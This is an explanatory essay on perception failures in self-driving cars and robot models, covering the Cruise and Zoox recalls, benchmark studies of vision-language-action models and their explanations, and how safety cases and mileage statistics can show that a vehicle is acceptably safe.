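In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticises Cruise for blacking out many paragraphs and figures in Exponent's analysis, and even the number of cameras on the car. He also notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants, which is a reason for caution. But some of Exponent's findings are plainly unfavourable to Cruise, such as those about the pedestrian's visible legs and the time available for braking.

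Some of the missing details affect the main dispute. The public version gives the woman's speed when the Nissan hit her, 2.6 mph, but not her direction. Koopman thinks she may have been walking back towards the kerb. If so, she was already heading for the Cruise car's lane, and the software made a more ordinary mistake in predicting that she would stay out of its path than in failing to foresee a collision between two other road users.

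Cruise also removed most of the explanation of how the software tracked the woman in the last seconds, how it ranked collisions by severity and where it allowed the car to pull over. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell why the braking command came so late, or be sure that a correct map would have kept the car still. Exponent did not calculate how much lower the impact speed would have been if the car had braked slightly earlier. It relied on data from Cruise and did not review the company's wider safety systems or culture.

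### The recall

Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 driving systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, the software could make the car pull over when it should stay where it is. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary after it hit the woman.

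The filing doesn't describe how the update works. It might locate impacts more accurately, or it might keep the car still after any suspected contact with a person. The second approach would be more robust because it wouldn't depend on tracking someone the sensors can barely detect. The filing also doesn't state that the car would have avoided the first impact with the update.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the defect could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's chief executive had called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and the fleet kept running for more than three weeks afterward. But a large fleet could still have such collisions regularly. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in late 2025, the estimate would mean one every 5 to 50 weeks.

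California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had left out information about the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless service two days later. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before restarting the service.

NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise had stopped operating. It made no finding on whether the cars should have slowed down earlier.

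A related problem appeared at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in May 2025. An e-scooter hit an empty Zoox car in San Francisco, and the rider fell beside it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the car continued its turn and then stopped without touching the rider again, and the rider had minor injuries. Zoox acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stopped or very slow car could, in rare cases, start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it.

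The recall covered 270 vehicles. According to heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*, the company said its update would improve tracking and further prevent the car from moving when a vulnerable road user is nearby. The restriction on movement matters because tracking is least reliable when a person is on the ground beside the car. To be safe in that situation, the software has to keep a record that someone was nearby and hold the car still until it has located them.

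## Do the same failures occur in models that go straight from images to movement?

Uber's software kept losing a pedestrian's tracking history in Tempe, and Cruise's software in San Francisco passed a wrong position to the program that chose what to do after a collision. A vision-language-action model has no separate tracker or object list, so it can't fail in exactly these ways. But in tests published in 2025 and 2026, such models missed objects, reached for objects that weren't there and produced reasoning that did not match their movements.

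Almost all of these tests used simulation or recorded driving data. The cars in the Tempe, San Francisco and BlueCruise crashes had separate functions for detecting objects and braking, so those investigations are only indirect evidence about models that go straight from images to movement.

### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA describes one such driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model receives the past two seconds of images from several cameras and of the car's own movement, plus optional text such as a navigation instruction. Software converts these inputs into a single sequence of tokens for a neural network to process. Each token is a list of numbers that can represent part of an image, a word or a movement.

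A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, processes the sequence and generates a short explanation, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." A second, smaller network, called the action expert, then produces the path. The path has 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, and each point has an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns). The action expert starts with 128 random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps:

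a ← a + 0.1 × v(a, images, past movement, explanation)

Here a is the list of numbers and v is the correction the network calculates. During training, developers mix a driver's recorded path with random noise, and the network learns to predict the difference between the two. Each of the ten steps therefore moves the random numbers closer to a path a driver might have taken.

According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert can use the vision-language model's internal results for the images and the car's past movement, in addition to the explanation. The car can therefore do something other than what the explanation describes.

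In NVIDIA's tests on city streets, the whole process took 99 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a real car, but it does not measure how often the model makes dangerous errors.

Models for robot arms work similarly. They take images of a table and an instruction such as "pick up the bowl", and output movements of the arm and gripper, usually several at a time.

| Failure | Chain of separate programs | Vision-language-action model |
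|---|---|---|
| Flickering | The label changes and the tracker may lose the object's history | Consecutive plans conflict, such as passing on the left and then on the right |
| Missed object | The object list has no entry for it | The object has too little influence on the movement |
| Phantom object | The car brakes for a false detection | The robot reaches for an absent object, or the car stops for one |
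| Wrong position | The box is in the wrong place | The robot moves to where the object was in training |
| Old information | Each program adds a delay | The machine finishes a set of movements before using a new image |
| Lost uncertainty | A later program ignores the probabilities | The network may keep the uncertainty, but this is hard to check |

### How far a car travels on an old image

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second. Its model takes in a new image twice a second, but the car follows each plan for a full second. It therefore travels 15 metres on each plan, and the image taken halfway through has no effect. If the model also needs 0.1 seconds to process an image, a person who steps into the road just after the car takes an image it will plan from won't affect its movement for 1.1 seconds, during which it travels 16.5 metres.

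If the car instead replaced its plan after every image, the longest delay would be 0.6 seconds, during which it would travel 9 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would take another 16 metres, so the car would stop about a metre short of a person 26 metres ahead. A car that finished its current plan before starting a new one would hit the person at about 35 km/h.

This delay depends on how much of a plan the agent carries out before it uses a new image, so a long plan doesn't cause it by itself. Alpamayo-R1's path, for example, covers 6.4 seconds, but the car can replace it after a fraction of a second.

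A drawback of replacing plans more often is that consecutive plans may conflict. The action expert starts from random numbers, so two nearly identical images can lead to different paths. Suppose the same car must move 1.5 metres sideways within two seconds to get around an obstacle, and can accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared. If it steers left throughout, it can move 4 metres. If it alternates between left and right every half second, it moves only 1 metre and hits the obstacle. If it alternates every second, it moves 2 metres and gets past.

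Some evidence of such swings comes from *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Alpamayo's explanations switched between turning left and turning right at consecutive steps. The model still drove well by the usual scores, so its path may have been steadier than its text. This is similar to label flickering, except that the model has no stored track to lose.

Simulated robots also do badly when they act late. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that each ran ten steps at a time. Delaying the commands cut the models' success rate to an average of 48% of normal, while dropping some commands cut it to 70%. This may be because a robot can correct a missed command at the next step, while a constant delay makes every command out of date.

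### Robots that reach for missing objects

Many researchers test robot models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. The best models succeed more than 95% of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny changes in where the objects start. A model can therefore do well by repeating movements it has memorised.

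Zhou and colleagues tested for this by changing the scenes and instructions. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached to the bottle's usual place and grasped at the air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before.

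A conventional system that detected no bottle would normally have no target to reach for, but these models had no step at which a missing object would stop the movement. Moving the objects also caused failures. On one group of tasks, it reduced the success rates of the well-known models OpenVLA and π0 to zero, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change, including different lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position lowered success rates the most. When the camera moved, the success rate of one model, UniVLA, fell from 95.2% to 4.3%.

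The researchers also found that some models paid little attention to the instruction, which can make a model look robust to changes in wording. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well without an instruction as with one. When asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models tended to carry out the original task anyway.

Newer models do much better on the same test. The table gives four models' success rates on LIBERO-Plus, with each result's publication year. The 2026 figures come from *RoboSeed* and *ΔWAM*.

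| Model (year of result) | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different position |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2025) | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

Across all seven kinds of change, ΔWAM succeeded 87.8% of the time, and ABot-M0 succeeded 80.0% of the time without any extra training on the changed scenes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The near-total failures of 2025 are therefore no longer typical, but camera position is still a common weakness. The model introduced in the *Decoupling* paper succeeded only 9.8% of the time after the camera moved.

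In a test from late 2026, Chen and colleagues ran seven models through 93,800 simulated trials with 22 kinds of disturbance. The disturbances reduced the models' success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success to about a third of the normal rate. The effect of motion blur varied widely between models. Under the strongest blur, π0.5 kept less than 1% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%.

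In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, such as the camera mounting, the strength of the arm's response and the height of the table. The average success rate of nine models fell from 93% to 77% at medium severity and to 51% at the highest. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the images unchanged. A developer could therefore fix a model's apparent perception problems and still have a robot that fails when its arm responds differently.

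All of these results come from simulated robots, and the researchers chose how severe each disturbance would be. Researchers can use the tests to find weaknesses and compare models, but not to predict how often a physical robot would fail in a warehouse.

### Do driving models use the camera?

A driving model could also ignore its images and often still be right, because most driving consists of continuing straight ahead. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes with the images and then with black images. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with the real images and 59.5% with the black ones. People got 93.3% right with clear images.

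The questions often named the camera and the object's position in the image, so a model could guess which way the object was going without seeing the image. But the largest version of Qwen2-VL did need the images. Without them, its score fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, which is worse than guessing among three options.

Some models were more likely to answer that they couldn't tell when a question mentioned that the image was damaged. Without such a hint, they often gave a plausible answer anyway. A car would need to detect that its cameras are failing without being told.

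This study tested older models, which answered questions instead of driving. More recent evidence suggests that driving models use their cameras. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) blanked the images given to four models on recorded real drives. The planned paths moved by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 metres, and their end points by 4.9 to 9.4 metres. The researchers did not measure whether the new paths were safe, so a model might have responded to the missing images without slowing down.

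A model can also fail by using the image but responding to the wrong part of it. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk and another car parked at the roadside. The green light is why the approaching car can proceed. The pedestrian doesn't affect it yet but would if they stepped into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant.

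The researchers tested ten driving models and three general ones on questions about such relationships. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four of the 13 did worse than chance. They also asked the models to plan a path for a changed scene, such as one where the light was red instead. Most either overreacted or kept nearly the same path. Models that answered the questions well were no more likely to plan accurate paths, so a developer can't test a model's driving by asking it questions about the road.

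### When the explanation and the movement disagree

A model's explanation can replace the record that a conventional system keeps of its detections and predictions only if the explanation is connected to the movement. In some designs the explanation has no direct effect on the movement, because the network produces the text and the path separately from the same images, as *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains. If such a model crashed after writing "keep speed because the road is clear", investigators would not be justified in concluding from the text that it had missed the pedestrian.

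Manalu and colleagues tested the connection by changing the text while keeping the images the same. They rewrote each model's explanation to give a different decision, such as moving right instead of left, and compared the effect with that of a harmless rewording. For Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, the new decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than the rewording did, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally had a larger effect than changing its meaning.

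Nguyen and colleagues did similar experiments in the CARLA simulator and found that text affected ORION's movement, but not because of what the text meant. They took an explanation that made ORION brake and shuffled its words, and ORION braked about as much as it had with the original. When they replaced the whole text with repetitions of the word "depicts", it braked almost twice as much.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When the researchers inserted text about a car that wasn't there, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. They then placed real obstacles on the road, and the vehicle stopped every time. When they added text stating that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car.

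When a model's explanation influences its movement, an error in the explanation can affect the movement too, much as a wrong label did in Uber's software. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its explanations mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When researchers replaced the explanations with an instruction to accelerate, the model completed the route every time.

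The two studies seem to disagree about how strongly Alpamayo's text affects its driving, probably in part because of the images. NVIDIA trained the model on real roads, so CARLA's artificial scenes were unfamiliar, and the model may have relied more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits. In both studies, the meaning of the text had some effect, but strong visual evidence could outweigh it.

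Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited explanations matched the planned path. When AutoVLA's text mentioned a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5, this happened in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance.

The Alpamayo figure may exaggerate the mismatch. It is based on which side of the car's starting direction the path ended on. But on a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up further to the right. Many of Alpamayo's explanations describe such small movements within the lane.

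Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this problem by having people judge the path in its surroundings. They examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because they described the scene wrongly. One, for example, described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path.

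People judged seven of the 26 paths that didn't match the text unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did match. The researchers had chosen the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving. But they suggest that a disagreement between text and path is a useful warning sign.

Developers can train a model so that its explanations and actions agree. NVIDIA reports in *Alpamayo-R1* that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved this consistency by 37%. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after this training. However, the later version often planned a better path even when its explanation was unchanged or worse.

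The researchers distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the result, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached it. Passengers may care mainly about whether reasoning improves the result, but investigators need to know how the model reached it. The researchers then trained a model with rewards for explanations that fitted the scene, made sense from step to step and matched the action. It responded better than a leading existing model to rare, artificially edited situations. They acknowledge that even a perfectly consistent explanation could be a justification produced alongside the decision rather than its cause.

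### Does a single model pass on fewer errors?

The main argument for a single model is that developers don't have to decide in advance which information the next program will receive. In the conventional chain, later programs often don't use the detector's uncertainty. In Alpamayo, the action expert can use the network's internal results directly, so the car could slow down for a half-recognised shape even if the network never labels it.

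Developers can also train the whole model on the movement it produces. Training on paths rewards a model less for detecting objects that don't affect the driving, such as distant parked cars, than conventional detector training does. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that in simulation, a model that produced explanations as well as paths left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. This supports adding explanations to a single model, but the comparison did not include a conventional chain.

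Training a model directly on movement can also leave it weak in dangerous situations. A common training goal is to minimise the average distance between the planned path and a recorded driver's path, which counts a one-metre error on an empty road the same as a one-metre error beside a cyclist. Dangerous situations are also rare in recorded driving, so the model has few examples to learn from. NVIDIA describes end-to-end models as fragile in rare, safety-critical situations.

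The case against a single model is that its errors are harder to diagnose. In Tempe, investigators could see that the software had detected the woman, misclassified her and predicted the wrong path for her. If a vision-language-action model had driven into her, they would have had the images, the car's path and perhaps an explanation unrelated to the model's decision. They might not have been able to tell whether the model had missed her, expected her to stop or given too little weight to avoiding her.

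Investigators could still experiment on the model. Manalu and colleagues removed objects from recorded images and ran the models again. The new explanations no longer mentioned those objects, but the paths did not always follow the explanations. After a crash, investigators could similarly edit the images to replace a pedestrian pushing a bicycle with one walking alone. If the model then braked, the bicycle had probably contributed to the failure. The test would require the original images, the same version of the model and the same random numbers. It could show which changes affect the path, but not what happened inside the network.

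This evidence does not establish which design is safer, because the robot tests compare models of the same general kind and the driving studies mostly examine explanations. A fair comparison would run a single model and a conventional chain in the same car, with the same sensors and on the same routes, and count the dangerous errors each makes.

### Adding a separate collision check

Developers can combine the two designs by having a single model propose a path and separate software check it before the car moves. Yu and colleagues describe two existing ways to do this check. One, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, sets formal limits on the car's motion, such as minimum distances. The other compares the path with the predicted movement of nearby road users and hands control to a simpler fallback system if a collision is possible.

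The second approach brings back some of the conventional chain's problems. To predict where a pedestrian will go, the check needs its own detection, tracking and path prediction. If the check loses the pedestrian's history, it may approve a path that leads into the pedestrian. A simpler check could use lidar points directly, as Autoware's second channel does, but it would react later to someone approaching from the side.

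A separate check is most useful when it fails in different situations from the main model. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous paths in clear conditions but none in strong glare, and one dangerous path in ten occurs in glare. The share it misses is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%

This is about 11 times the 1% we would expect from tests in clear conditions. Using a different kind of sensor for the check, such as radar or lidar, would reduce this overlap.

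Yu and colleagues propose another kind of check, which compares the model's explanation with its path. Their best version also compares the path with the lanes on the map, so that it doesn't mistake following a bend for changing lanes. It flagged most of the unsafe paths that did not match their explanations, but false alarms were common. It also can't be expected to catch a dangerous path that matches its explanation, such as continuing ahead with the explanation that the road is clear when someone is standing in it.

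The developers must also decide what the car does when a path fails a check. Like Uber and Ford, they have to choose between unnecessary braking and delay. If the fallback starts only after several warnings in a row, the car keeps following a path that has already failed the check.

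## What would a safety case have to show about perception?

A developer who adds safeguards such as a collision check still has to convince someone else that the whole car is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claims. A good safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat each claim, called defeaters.

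For example, a developer might claim that a car detects pedestrians 60 metres away in the dark and offer 500 successful track tests as evidence. The argument connecting the tests to the claim would be that the track resembles a city street. One defeater would be that every test dummy wore light clothes. The developer would then have to test dummies in dark clothes or narrow the claim.

### What the standards ask for

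Several published standards and methods guide this work. UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024, both for road vehicles. The University of York offers two free methods, AMLAS for machine-learning components and SACE for whole autonomous systems.

| Document | What it asks of the developer |
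|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole product, an independent assessment, responses to long lists of possible hazards, and measurements after release that could show the case to be wrong |
| ISO 21448 | A search for situations in which the system causes harm although nothing has malfunctioned |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, data management and a safety argument for the AI parts of a vehicle |
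| AMLAS | A safety argument for one machine-learning component, from its requirements and training data to its use in the full system |
| SACE | A safety argument for the whole machine in its surroundings, including what it does when it leaves the conditions it was built for |

ISO 21448 is the standard most relevant to the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. The older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software fault. Uber's system reported no sensor failures, and the engineers Cruise hired identified no hardware or software failure in its car. Koopman concludes that developers must also account for "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but is still inadequate.

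Under ISO 21448, the developer lists the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, changes the system where the risk is too high, and tests it again. The developer then looks for dangerous situations that nobody had listed and estimates how likely the car is to meet another one. But as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, each organisation has to decide for itself how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

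### A published case for a simulated braking system

Companies seldom publish a full safety case. Borg and colleagues published one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, whose six stages cover the scope of the case, safety requirements, data, training, testing and integration into the full system. They produced 34 pieces of evidence, even though SMIRK works only in clear daylight on rural roads, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

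SMIRK's radar detects objects less than four seconds from a collision. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network filters out images that don't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. If the object passes both checks and meets a few simple rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The researchers tested the two networks on 208,884 images that they had kept out of the training.

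| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK needed the filter to meet the limit on false detections, but the filter increased the number of missed pedestrians almost 18-fold. Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met every requirement, but for the five-image sequences it met only the looser limit in their results and failed the one they had originally written down.

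The averages also don't show which people the filter made the system miss. The test images showed three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. The filter caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker. He appears in about 29,000 of the close images, so the filter made the system miss him in roughly 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit. The researchers checked the limit for pedestrians as a whole and separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group. The system missed the boy in less than 1% of close images.

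The filter probably rejected the road worker because nobody in the training data looked like him. It was meant to guard against unfamiliar objects, but it also made the car less likely to brake for people who looked unfamiliar.

The images also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they are frames from fewer than 1,900 scripted scenes and consecutive frames look almost the same. The simulator shows only what the researchers put into a scene, so the system never had to tell a pedestrian from a signpost or a shadow. In the few images where the pedestrian was partly hidden, the full system missed the pedestrian 22% of the time.

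The researchers also ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second, which suggests that it began braking just before impact.

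SMIRK still scored a delay of zero in that scenario, because the researchers started timing only when the radar first reported an imminent collision. The score therefore leaves out any delay before that report. A developer of a real car would need to time the response from the moment the person comes into view.

### A case for one crossing

Consider the claim "the car will not hit a person crossing mid-block at night". No evidence could establish it, since someone could step out from behind a van five metres ahead. A claim that a developer could defend has to state its conditions:

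*On lit city streets, at up to 20 metres per second (45 mph), the car will stop for a person crossing away from a crosswalk in at least 999 of 1,000 cases, provided that the person has been in the sensors' view for 3 seconds.*

At that speed, the car travels 60 metres in 3 seconds. It needs about 32 metres to stop under the braking limits that Uber adopted after the Tempe crash. That leaves 28 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to detect the person, track them, predict their path and decide to brake.

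Under the limits Uber used at the time of the crash, the car needed about 42 metres, which leaves 0.9 seconds. Action suppression alone took one second, so Uber could have worked out with simple arithmetic, before any road test, that its car did not satisfy this claim.

A developer who keeps the newer limits would need evidence for each step:

| Step | What the developer has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
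| Detection | The sensors find the person from 60 m away | Night tests with dark clothes, bicycles, pushchairs and wheelchairs, and with people partly hidden |
| Tracking | The system keeps the person's history when the label changes or a frame is missing | Recorded crossings with false labels and gaps inserted |
| Path prediction | The system predicts the crossing early enough, without needing a crosswalk or a correct label | Recorded crossings, scored by when the prediction first becomes correct |
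| Braking | The car brakes as soon as it predicts a collision, and also brakes when it can only soften the impact | Track tests at the top speed on wet and dry roads |
| Supervision | If the case relies on a person, that person notices the failure and acts in time | Gaze recordings and response times from ordinary shifts |

The Tempe car would have passed the first step, because its radar detected the woman 107 metres away. A safety case based mainly on sensor range would have looked convincing. Tracking and path prediction would both have failed, because the prediction depended on an unbroken "pedestrian" label. A developer whose system predicts paths this way must also show how often labels change at night, including for people with bicycles.

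Uber's replay of the crash with newer software would be evidence that path prediction works for that one crossing, but it would be very weak evidence that tracking works.

The Cruise crash exposes a different weakness in the safety case, because the woman was at a crosswalk and the claim does not apply to her. Removing the words "away from a crosswalk" would bring the first impact within the claim, since she had been in the car's view for more than 30 seconds. The dragging would still fall outside it. Cruise would have needed a separate claim that the car stays still after hitting a person, with evidence that it does so when the sensors have lost them.

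Developers also have to check that the evidence covers every speed at which people can use the system. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but Ford's pedestrian detection worked only up to 50 mph. Between 50 and 80 mph, a safety claim about pedestrians would have depended entirely on the driver and the driver monitoring system.

### When two safeguards fail together

A safety case can combine several imperfect safeguards. If the machine misses 1 dangerous crossing in 100 and a human supervisor misses 1 in 10, together they miss

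1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000

This is correct only if the machine's failures and the supervisor's are independent. The safety case has to show how often the supervisor misses a person whom the machine has also missed.

The operator in Tempe looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Suppose a supervisor misses everything while looking away and 1 hazard in 10 while watching. The supervisor then misses

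1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40%

of hazards, and the combined rate rises to 1 in 250.

Improving the machine can also make the supervisor less attentive. If the machine's miss rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 while the supervisor's doubles from 40% to 80%, the car's combined miss rate falls from 1 in 250 to 1 in 1,250. A tenfold improvement in the machine then makes the car only five times safer.

Two machines can have the same problem. Suppose a second camera system replaces the supervisor and also misses 1 hazard in 10 in ordinary conditions, but half of the first system's misses happen in glare that blinds both. The combined rate is then

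1/100 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 0.55%

or about 1 in 180. If the second system failed every time the first did, the rate would be 1 in 100, and the second system would add nothing.

The NTSB reasoned similarly about Uber, without using numbers. It held that the effect of removing one layer of protection depends on how well the remaining layers can detect a hazard and respond. By that reasoning, Uber should have assessed the combined effect of limiting automatic braking and switching to a single operator.

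SMIRK's safety case also relies on a human. The researchers rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver could still brake. That is reasonable for a driver who is steering and watching the road, but in a car that usually drives itself, a developer would need to measure how often the driver actually brakes. One way is to stage harmless failures on a closed track after hours of uneventful driving. Uber could also have used the cabin videos it was already recording to estimate how often its operators looked away from the road.

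### How many miles without a death?

Developers could try to avoid all this by pointing to a long record of safe driving. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how long the record must be. If the true rate of deaths per mile is r, the chance of driving N miles without one is about

e^(−rN)

If the death rate is r per mile, the probability of driving N miles without a death falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N miles without a death, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ N.

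In 2024, about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet is no worse, its developer would need

3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

without a single death. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in late 2025, that would take almost two and a half years. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles.

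This test requires a fleet to drive 250 million miles without a death. A fleet as safe as human drivers would fail it about 95% of the time, and a fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would still fail about 45% of the time.

Uber's record before the crash would have proved very little about safety. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. With no deaths over that distance, we could rule out only rates above roughly 540 deaths per 100 million miles, about 450 times the national rate.

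A claim about one type of crash requires even more driving. If one road death in ten involved a pedestrian crossing mid-block at night, the developer would need 2.5 billion miles of ordinary driving, or 24 years at Waymo's 2025 pace. The software would also change many times during that time. A new version can bring new faults, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses, so miles driven with an older version are weaker evidence about the current one.

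Testing the dangerous situation directly is much faster. To support the figure of 999 in 1,000 claimed above, a developer needs about 3,000 staged or simulated crossings without a failure. The crossings must vary and resemble those on real streets, because 3,000 repetitions with the same dummy would mostly show that the car can stop for that dummy.

SMIRK never braked for an object in 13 test scenarios or in randomly altered versions of them. By the same rule, even if those 26 tests had been a fair sample of what the car would meet, they could not exclude false braking in 11% of such encounters.

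### Who would have written Uber's safety case?

At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's automated driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations also assessed those risks, but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB found that the division had not adequately managed the risk that its software would misclassify a pedestrian crossing mid-block or mispredict their path.

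The NTSB assessed Uber against the four parts of a safety management system, an approach that began in aviation. A company sets safety policies, looks for risks and decides how to control them, checks whether the controls work, and trains its staff. Uber fell short on all four. It required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but gave the Tempe operator none of them. Its only communication with operators about fatigue was a memo sent to their supervisors the month before the crash.

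These failings would have undermined a safety case even if Uber had written one. The case might have cited the ban on phones as evidence that operators watched the road, but a rule is evidence of what people do only if the company checks that they follow it. Uber knew that some operators broke the ban, and it rarely checked the others.

Uber later created an independent safety department and hired people with more than 20 years of experience to run it. In 2019, the company told the NTSB that it expected to have a full safety management system by 2024. The NTSB considered these organisational changes potentially the most valuable in the long term, ahead of the software changes.

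### Do safety cases mislead the people who write them?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases used in certification invite confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, and pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

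A well-known example of her argument is the British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

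SMIRK's safety case shows milder signs of the same problem. The researchers used a looser limit in their results than in their requirements, and the system met the looser one. The people who inspected the requirements came from the organisations that built the system. None of this suggests bad faith. The researchers had nothing to sell, but a company with a launch date would have a stronger motive to overlook such details.

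Defenders of safety cases reply that these criticisms are reasons to write them differently. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger. Some engineers have writers start with the defeaters (reasons the safety argument could be wrong) and try to eliminate them one by one. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who has less reason to want a favourable answer, although an assessor paid by the developer may still feel some pressure.

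Publishing the evidence also helps. Borg and colleagues released their test counts, so outsiders can see how the filter handled the road worker. This may be hard to repeat in industry. The project's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the researchers removed most of the information about who had contributed what.

Leveson's objection is stronger against a safety case written after the design is finished than against one written early enough to change the design. The main alternative, a fixed set of tests, can miss dangers outside the tested conditions. The Ford Mustang Mach-E, for example, did well in braking tests at speeds far below those of its fatal crashes. A regulator can require tests for the dangers it already knows about and a safety case for the rest.

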